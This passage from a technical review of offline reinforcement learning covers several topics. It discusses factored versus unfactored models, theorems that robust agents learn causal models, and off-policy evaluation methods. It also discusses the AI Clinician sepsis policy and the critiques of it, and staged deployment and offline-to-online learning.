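| B only | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 |

In each case the learner recommends combining the drugs, although either drug alone is better. The last column is more worrying because the sum fits the record perfectly, and the estimate would still be 2 if the combination were fatal. Structure saves the most data when combinations are missing from the record, but then the data can't be used to detect a mistake in the structure.

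If the drugs strengthen each other instead, the sum gives the wrong values but still leads to the right choice. Tang and colleagues advise against their method when an interaction opposes the drugs' separate effects. But they point out that doctors know many drug interactions. One can add a term for each interaction, they write, or go back to treating combinations as separate actions.

A wrong structure isn't always worse than none. Pitis and colleagues also studied an agent that moves around a square arena. In most of the arena, the horizontal part of its action changes only its horizontal position, and the vertical part changes only its vertical position. In the top right quarter, each part affects both positions. One model left out this exception.

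| Model | Error on the record's own distribution | Error on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfactored | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Factored, ignoring the exception | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Factored, with the exception | 0.23 | 0.33 |

These are mean squared errors multiplied by 100. Someone who tested only on held-out records would choose the unfactored model, which was the worst of the three on new combinations. The missed interaction did limited harm because it mattered in only part of the arena. It could do more harm to a policy that stayed in the top right quarter.

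### The case for simply training a larger model

One might object that nobody needs to specify such structure by hand. Large networks trained on varied data have learned a great deal without a causal graph, and they may also learn which things interact. Schölkopf and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking why we can't just train a huge model on an environment's behaviour under all possible interventions.

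Their main answer is that training lowers the error on the distributions in the data, but the worst-case error on an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large unless we assume something about how that shift relates to the training data. We also can't test in advance whether the data were varied enough. For example, two plants may behave identically in every recorded case but differently in an unrecorded one. A network of any size, trained on the same records in the same way, would make the same predictions for both.

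This is correct, but it applies to factored models too. They avoid the problem only by assuming independence, and the drug example shows how wrong they can be when that assumption fails. A worst-case bound also doesn't measure how well a large model handles the shifts that usually occur. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that bigger models trained on bigger datasets can often do well on benchmarks designed to test generalisation.

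A better argument for causal structure is that its assumptions are explicit, so an engineer or a doctor can check them. Another is that a learner that uses valid assumptions should do better than one that ignores them. The Pong results are consistent with the second argument, although they also suggest that the difference may become small when data are plentiful.

The objection is much stronger when the added data is varied than when it is more of the same. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that more data, memory and computing power will not solve every decision problem. When there is hidden confounding, for example, more records from the same doctors repeat the same bias. A randomised trial would remove that bias, and recordings of both boxes at the side of the table would give the learner the information it lacked.

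### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start from an agent that copes well with many changes to its environment and ask what it must know, whatever its design or training.

In the paper's setting, the agent makes a single decision to maximise a known utility. The environment consists of variables in a causal graph, some of which the agent may not see. A *local intervention* changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. A mixture applies different interventions with chosen probabilities. The agent receives a description of the change and must choose well without retraining.

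They prove that if the agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, then in almost all such environments its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. If the agent falls short of the best possible utility by at most $\delta$, its choices determine an approximate causal model. For small $\delta$, the model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under such interventions.

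An example shows how to infer a causal model from an agent's choices. An agent that can't examine a ward's patients decides whether the ward should give them antibiotics. Treatment is worth 1 for an infected patient and −1 for an uninfected one, and no treatment is worth 0, so the agent should treat if more than half of the patients are infected. We want to know the probability $p$ that a patient becomes infected if given a catheter.

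We tell the agent that a fraction $q$ of patients will get a catheter and that another intervention will keep the rest free of infection. The infection rate is then $qp$, where $p$ is the rate among patients with a catheter. We raise $q$ until the agent starts to recommend treatment. If this happens at $q=0.625$, then $0.625p=0.5$, so $p=0.8$. We then repeat the procedure without catheters, and the difference between the two infection rates is the effect of the catheter. If the agent may lose up to 0.1, it could switch at any infection rate between 45% and 55%, so we would know only that $p$ lies between 0.72 and 0.88.

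*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition behind the general result. To control an outcome under many disturbances, an agent has to take account of the outcome's causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones. A policy for a single, unchanging hospital doesn't need that much robustness. The original proof also excludes decisions that affect the environment, so it does not cover ordinary Markov decision processes. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version that allows such decisions.

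*General agents contain world models* (2025) varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. It shows that an agent that can reach enough different goals in a fixed, fully observed environment must have learned an accurate model of the transition rule. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier theorems give the agent an explicit label for its task or environment, and that one recovers the model by changing this label and observing how the policy responds. Without a label, the same information has to be in the agent's memory.

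None of this favours methods with explicit causal graphs over large networks. If a large network were robust enough, the theorem would imply that it had learned a causal model without anyone supplying one. Richens and Everitt mention a small example of something similar. A language model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello learned a representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions that could not occur in its training data.

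The theorem limits what anyone can learn from a fixed record. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. For example, the hospital record fitted two worlds with opposite best treatments, and a larger network would not help determine which treatment was better.

### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

An agent might get around this limit if it can run experiments after training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could learn from a fixed dataset how to run such experiments.

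Each episode in their first test had five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph. An expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and used what it found to maximize one chosen variable. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the most important influence on E or lay on the most important path to it.

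The agent earned close to the maximum reward in these episodes. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the change that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a second test with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent experimented correctly on sets it had never seen marked together. It had therefore learned how to find causal links, including ones missing from its data.

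Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the rewarded object in the training data always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape when each unique feature belonged to a different object. Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four worked examples of experiments in which one of two features mattered. It could apply the strategy to a third feature only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Chinchilla is an old model, so current ones may need less help.

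These results favour varied data over built-in causal graphs, but the data were unusual in containing an almost unlimited supply of systematic experiments by an expert, and the graphs were small. The agent also had to intervene during the test, because observing was not enough. Hospital records contain interventions too, but doctors choose them to help patients rather than to reveal causes, and often for unrecorded reasons. A treatment policy also could not try every drug on a new patient. The findings are more relevant to software or robots that can experiment safely.

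### A thousand times more data

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data is enough to keep improving offline learning. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times as many as in typical offline datasets. The four simulated tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two sizes of a button puzzle, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study of value learning and policy extraction.

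They trained four standard methods, including IQL and plain imitation. None solved all four tasks even with a billion steps, and all of them failed completely on the eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving far below 100%. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem, and neither did changes to the learning rate, network design and other settings.

Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. They demonstrate the problem with a simulated combination lock. In every state, the agent must choose the right one of two actions, and any mistake returns it to the start. Ordinary Q-learning estimates each state's value from the next one, so in a lock with 4,096 states an error can pass through thousands of estimates. Looking 64 steps ahead reduces this to 64 estimates. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but the ordinary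 version's values were much less accurate, and the errors grew with distance from the goal.

Shortening the chain helped on the main tasks too. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, samples several subgoals, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and uses a second policy to reach it. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them. A drawback of looking several steps ahead is that it assumes the recorded actions were nearly optimal over short stretches.

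This is good evidence that more data alone does not make standard offline methods work on long tasks, but it is not evidence for causal structure. Subgoals divide a task into shorter stretches of time without requiring knowledge of which objects affect which. Park and colleagues also deliberately removed the problem that causal structure is supposed to solve, by making sure the data covered what the tasks needed and dropping goals that would have required generalising beyond it. The eight cubes look well suited to swapping parts between recordings, since most of them lie still while the arm moves one, but the researchers did not try this.

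### World models for robots

Robotics researchers increasingly train *world models*, which predict what a robot will see or what will happen when it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term now covers models of the transition rule, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. In the theorems about agents, the term means only a model that one can recover from an agent's choices, so those theorems don't show that a video generator has learned what a robot's actions cause.

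*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) considers robots that see only part of their surroundings. It hypothesizes that a model can make realistic predictions without distinguishing between the effects of different actions. In one test task, a robot arm pushes an object that may be hidden behind another. The same camera image can come before a push that hits the object, one that misses it, and one that moves it somewhere the robot can still reach. A model trained only to predict plausible images might blend these outcomes, but the robot needs to tell them apart to plan its next push. Another task uses a maze whose corridors look alike but require different turns.

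Schölkopf and colleagues warn that many world models cover only part of the environment, and that whatever they leave out may have influenced both the recorded actions and the rewards. Such a model has the same hidden confounding as a hospital record that omits severity of illness, and more realistic images would not correct it.

A useful experiment would be to train factored and unfactored world models on the same robot recordings, gradually increase the amount and variety of data, and test both on combinations of objects missing from the recordings. The two-box experiment tested missing combinations without varying the amount of data, while Park and colleagues varied the amount of data but studied neither missing combinations nor world models. It is therefore unclear how varied the recordings would have to be for an unfactored model to do as well as a factored one.

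## Judging a policy before and during deployment

Someone has to judge a policy before it acts, whether it relies on pessimism, a causal graph or a very large dataset. Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data held out from training. They learn little about a new policy this way, because the old policy also chose the actions in the test data.

### Better ways to split a record

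Suppose doctors gave a drug to 10% of mild cases, and a model that predicts outcomes has an average squared error of 0.09 for those treated and 0.01 for the rest. In a random test set, the model's error for mild cases is $0.1\times0.09+0.9\times0.01=0.018$. Under a policy that treats all mild cases, the error is 0.09, five times as large.

Holding out a logging policy is more informative. If one team of doctors uses the drug more than other teams do, an analyst can estimate that team's results from everyone else's records and test the estimation method by comparing the estimate with what happened. This works only if the teams treat similar patients or the records include the differences between their patients. Holding out a hospital tests whether a policy still works with other patients, equipment and habits. Holding out the most recent period comes closest to real use, because a deployed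 policy applies only to patients who come after those in the training data.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays in Boston, and adds a test on a separate cohort of 571 patients from Peking University Third Hospital. It also keeps the models that score a policy separate from the model that helps select treatments, because using one model for both would count its errors as successes.

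Testing on data from a new site won't reveal hidden confounding if the doctors there have the same habits. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, data from a second hospital like the first would seem to confirm the wrong conclusion. No held-out team follows the new policy exactly, either, so evaluators still have to estimate the policy's value from other policies' data, which is called *off-policy evaluation*.

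### Reweighting recorded histories

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to histories that the new policy would produce more often. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of history $\tau$, then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau p_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\beta}\big[w(\tau)R(\tau)\big],\qquad w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The environment's factors cancel in the ratio, as before, so the weight depends only on the two policies. The estimate is the average of $wR$ over the record. It is correct on average if the state is complete, the logging probabilities $\beta$ are right, and the logging policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy would take.

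The drawback is very high variance. If the new policy always chooses one particular action in each state, and the logging policy chooses that action half the time, a 20-step history matches the new policy with probability $2^{-20}$, about once in a million episodes, and each match has a weight of about a million. A dataset of 3,608 stays has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one match. The estimate is 0 if there is no match and about 291 if there is one match with a return of 1, although no patient can have a return above 1.

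*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories. This keeps the estimate within the range of recorded returns but makes it biased in small samples. If only one patient's history matches the policy, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

*Per-decision* importance sampling uses the fact that later actions cannot affect earlier rewards. It weights the reward at step $t$ by the ratios up to that step only:

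$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\prod_{k\le t}\frac{\pi(a_k^i\mid s_k^i)}{\beta(a_k^i\mid s_k^i)}\right)r_t^i$$

In the example, a reward at the first step has a weight of 2 instead of a million. If the only reward is survival at the end of the stay, its weight is still a million.

### Estimating values with a model

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids these products. It trains a Q-function on the record as Q-learning does, but its targets use the new policy's action in the next state instead of the best-looking one:

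$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

The policy's estimated value is the average of $Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the starting states. The method does not need the logging probabilities, but it does need Bellman completeness, or something close to it, and data near the states and actions that the new policy would produce. Where such data is missing, the method extrapolates, and the estimate does not show where this has happened. The language-model study trained three such evaluators from different random seeds. Agreement between them rules out some accidents of training, but they could still share errors that come from the data, because all three learned from the same records.

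*Doubly robust* estimation combines a Q-function with importance weights. For a single decision,

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\hat\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

The estimate starts with the Q-function's prediction and adds a correction from the weighted errors on recorded actions. When there are several steps, the same correction applies at each step, from last to first. With unlimited data, the estimate is right if either $\hat Q$ or $\hat\beta$ is right.

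In the example with severe and mild patients, treating everyone would save 77.5%. Suppose the record includes severity. If $\hat Q$ wrongly predicts 0.7 for every treated patient but $\hat\beta$ gives the correct treatment probabilities, 0.9 for severe cases and 0.1 for mild ones, the correction adds 0.075 and the estimate is 0.775. If $\hat Q$ is correct but $\hat\beta$ is wrongly set to 0.5 for everyone, the prediction errors average to zero and the estimate is again 0.775. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.635.

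| Method | What has to be right | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The logging probabilities | Hardly any history matches the new policy |
| Per-decision weighting | The logging probabilities | The only reward comes at the end |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The Q-function's form | It guesses where records are missing |
| Doubly robust | The logging probabilities or the Q-function | Both are wrong, or the weights are very large |

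All four methods need a record of whatever influenced both the action and the outcome. If severity is missing, importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 2 and returns the misleading recorded rate, 0.635. Fitted Q-evaluation also estimates 0.635 for treatment, and the doubly robust correction to that estimate is zero. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which trains a simulator of sepsis patients, argues that importance sampling and simulation support each other when their results are consistent. That is reasonable for random error and for flaws in the simulator, but here every method gives the same wrong answer because severity is missing from the data.

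Experts can supply some of the missing information. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds their judgements about how untaken actions would have turned out. In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 episodes per dataset, perfectly accurate judgements raised the effective sample size to 994. Doctors' guesses about real patients would be less accurate and could share the biases of the doctors who made the original decisions.

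### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Sepsis is organ failure caused by infection. They built the policy as follows:

1. They took 17,083 admissions from the Boston database and described up to 72 hours of each in four-hour steps, using 48 variables.
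2. A clustering program sorted these steps into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions.
3. They counted how often each action led from one state to another and left out transitions seen fewer than five times.
4. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, they computed the best policy for these counts.
5. They built 500 such models, scored them by weighted importance sampling on held-out patients, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit.
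6. They tested that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

In the second database, the doctors' policy had a median estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and would have kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

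The estimated gain is hard to believe when converted into death rates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, approximate a policy's value by $\gamma^{T}(100-200m)$, where $T$ is the average number of steps and $m$ the death rate. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' value corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the actual in-hospital rate of 16.4%. The AI Clinician's value corresponds to a death rate between 1% and 2%. Even without discounting, the AI Clinician's death rate would be 8%, about a third of the doctors' rate calculated the same way. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

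Months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had shown on similar data how such estimates go wrong. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a treatment history that fully matched the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because only patients healthy enough not to need treatment match that policy.

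They also tested the argument that the AI Clinician's learned policy is good because mortality was lowest when doctors' doses were close to it. The same pattern appeared for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels were so low that the three policies looked much alike on the graph. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for the AI Clinician's policy.

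Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient's weight above zero. But one disagreement between the doctor and the recommendation still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 compared with agreement at the same step, so patients whose doctors often disagreed have almost no effect on the estimate.

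Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the evaluation ignored hard cases, because the deaths of the sickest patients don't count against a policy that would have treated them differently from their doctors. They also objected to the four-hour steps. A fall in blood pressure, the vasopressor given in response and the recovery can all be recorded in one row, so the data may show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. In their own version of the method, the policy recommended no treatment while one patient's blood pressure stayed low for hours.

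In reply, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) rightly argue in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this last example proves little. Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues agree that the score for giving no drugs reflects the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. That rules out one form of the bias, but other unusual groups of patients could still dominate the estimate.

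The reply also reports that the model predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, compared with an actual 22.5%. Like a random test split, this checks the model only under the old policy. The reply notes that in more than two thirds of states, doctors took the recommended action over 5% of the time, which gives some coverage of single actions but very little of sequences. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only one 14-step stay in about 16,000 would match it throughout. Komorowski and colleagues say plainly that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing.

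Another problem is that records can omit the reasons for treatment decisions. Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) explains that the records do not label these decisions, and cites studies in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. A policy that imitates such data could learn to stop the drug in the sickest patients. The 2018 study tried to exclude these cases by removing patients who had been taken off vasopressors and died within 24 hours of the end of the recorded period. But because this rule depends on the outcome, it removes patients who died after the drug was stopped and keeps those who survived, which can make stopping look safer than it is.

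Later work has looked more closely at safety and at how doctors use such advice. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the AI Clinician against four predefined clinical hazards. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a different sepsis model. Using weighted importance sampling on 6,928 held-out patients, they estimated the model's value at 2.97 points above the doctors'. Among patients for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely, the estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors'. The margin of error for that difference included zero, but the model did significantly worse relative to doctors in this group than among other patients.

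They then gave six complex written cases to 228 physicians and compared their choices with the ratings of five experts. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of cases without advice and 56.3% with the model's recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have given 31.8%. Physicians often adjusted poor recommendations into similar but better plans. In a hospital, a doctor who has seen the advice would choose the treatment, so an offline estimate for the model alone does not measure the policy that would be used.

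### An estimate that a live test confirmed

Off-policy evaluation has done better on websites. In 2011 Lihong Li, Wei Chu and other researchers at Yahoo published a test that used visits in which software had picked the featured news story at random. To evaluate a new recommendation algorithm, they replayed these visits and kept the ones where the algorithm picked the story the visitor had actually seen. They also ran several algorithms on live visitors, and the offline estimates agreed well with the live results.

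The conditions were close to ideal. Software chose the stories at random, so no hidden variable could have influenced both the choice and the click. Each visit involved a single decision, so the policy's choice had to match the logged one only once. With 20 possible stories, a million logged visits leave about 50,000 matches, enough to estimate a click rate of 5% to within about 0.2 percentage points. A live test is also quick and low-risk, because clicks arrive within seconds and a bad recommendation does little harm. Sepsis records have none of these advantages. The success at Yahoo therefore supports randomising logged decisions wherever it is safe, but it does not justify trusting estimates from hospital data.

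### A fair test of a causal method

A causal method needs the same scrutiny as any other policy, plus some tests of whether the causal part is what helps. The experiments in the earlier sections suggest five requirements:

1. *A strong pessimistic comparison.* The alternative should be a current method such as ReBRAC or a well-tuned model-based one, with the same inputs and the same effort spent on tuning. An agent that receives only the true causes should face an ordinary agent that receives the same inputs.
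2. *Removal of the graph alone.* The network, the penalty and the training data should stay the same. The test of BECAUSE without causal discovery came close to this.
3. *A deliberately wrong graph.* It should have as many arrows as the right one, but in the wrong places. Suppose a method scores 50 without a graph, 58 with a wrong one and 60 with the right one. Most of the gain then comes from having fewer connections to estimate, and only 2 points come from knowing the causes.
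4. *Shifts that someone else chose.* A method that assumes stable mechanisms will do well if its developers change only the spurious inputs. The tests should also include real changes of site or period, and some changes that break the method's assumptions.
5. *A list of assumptions that no data can check.* Examples are that no hidden variable affected both action and outcome, that an instrument works only through the action, and that two drugs never given together do not interact.

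Few of the studies described so far meet more than two or three of these requirements. The comparison with a wrong graph is probably the easiest to add, since it needs no new data or baseline. Developers can't check some assumptions with any data, but they can at least report how much the recommended action would change if each one were false.

### Deploying in stages

A policy can start in silent mode, in which it receives live data but nobody sees its recommendations. This reveals missing inputs, unfamiliar patients and frequent disagreements with doctors, but not what would have happened to patients if doctors had followed its advice. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for an observational study of this kind in four intensive care units. According to Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2*,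 off-duty doctors first reviewed the system's advice on batches of patient data. The next step is a bedside pilot in four units to test whether the system can run in real time, with a large randomised trial to follow.

The trial is the stage that can show a benefit. Detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35% with 80% power takes about 1,500 patients in each group. Larger effects need far fewer, so even a small trial can settle a question that records cannot. For example, the hospital record with hidden severity is consistent with treatment raising survival by 15 percentage points or lowering it by 17. A trial with 100 patients in each group would very probably show which is true, because the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points.

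### Choosing which policy to improve online

Where practice is safe, online data can also improve the policy. It is hard to know in advance which of several offline policies will benefit most, because off-policy estimates are unreliable and further training can make a policy worse. Bozkurt and colleagues spread a fixed budget of one million online steps over 16 candidates, trained with four algorithms and four settings of each. Their method works as follows:

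1. It trains each candidate online for 4,000 steps and tests it for 1,000.
2. It fits a straight line to each candidate's latest scores and forecasts its future score, with a margin of uncertainty.
3. It picks the candidate that needs the smallest multiple of its margin to reach the best score so far, and trains and tests it again.
4. It updates the forecast and repeats from step 3 until the budget runs out, then returns the policy with the best test score.

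The scores below are averages over nine simulated environments. Zero is the score of random actions, and 100 is the best that any candidate could have reached with the full budget.

| Use of the online budget | Score |
|---|---|
| Select the best offline policy, without further training | 28.6 |
| Train one randomly chosen candidate | 64.3 |
| Divide the budget equally among all candidates | 63.1 |
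| Switch between candidates according to the forecasts | 82.3 |

In the mazes, a randomly chosen offline policy did worse than random actions, although it often improved quickly with practice. The method did less well in environments where no candidate improved for a long time, because it used much of the budget looking for one that would.

A million steps of online data is as much as the biggest offline datasets in the study contain. At one step per hour, it would be more than twice as many patient-hours as the Californian vasopressin record could hold. The score also counts only the final policy, not the failures while learning it. The amount of online data and the failures both matter much more for patients than for simulated robots.

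### Using the record to shorten the experiment

Offline data can reduce the number of online trials needed, but can mislead if conditions have changed. In *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study single decisions for which the user knows an upper limit on the change. For each action, their method takes the median of three numbers: the average online reward so far, a random draw from the range of values that the online data make plausible, and a similar draw that also uses the offline data. It then tries the action with the highest median. If the offline data are badly off, the draw that uses them tends to be the highest or lowest of the three, so it is not selected as the median.

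In theory, ignoring constants, 100 offline records of an action that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ replace about $100\,(1-3\omega/\Delta)$ online trials of it, where $\omega$ measures the shift. With $\Delta=0.3$, they replace 80 trials if $\omega=0.02$ and none if $\omega$ is 0.1 or more. A known limit on the shift is essential, because earlier results show that without any prior knowledge of the shift, no method can always do better than one that ignores the offline data.

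Causal bounds can play a similar role when there is hidden confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues call this *causal offline-to-online learning* and treat it first for single decisions and then for sequences. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 80% of patients, of whom 40% recovered, and drug B to the other 20%, of whom 70% recovered. Without assumptions about hidden differences between the patients, the recovery rate would be between 32% and 52% if everyone got A, and between 14% and 94% if everyone got B.

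The ranges overlap, as such ranges always do, but A's recovery rate cannot exceed 0.52. If 28 of 40 new patients recover on B, the 95% interval for B runs from about 0.55 to 0.82. This is entirely above 0.52, so the experiment can stop without giving A to anyone. This requires that the new patients are like those in the record and that recovery means the same thing in both groups. An action's bound does not reduce the experimentation needed when its upper limit is above the best action's true value, as it is for both options in the example with severe and mild patients.

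After deployment, the new policy becomes the logging policy for the next one. The next evaluation will be easier if the hospital stores the policy's action probabilities and randomises between two treatments in a few of the cases where doctors are undecided. The randomised cases also help with monitoring. If outcomes worsen equally under both treatments, the patient population or the hospital has probably changed. A growing gap between the treatments suggests that the policy's advice is out of date.
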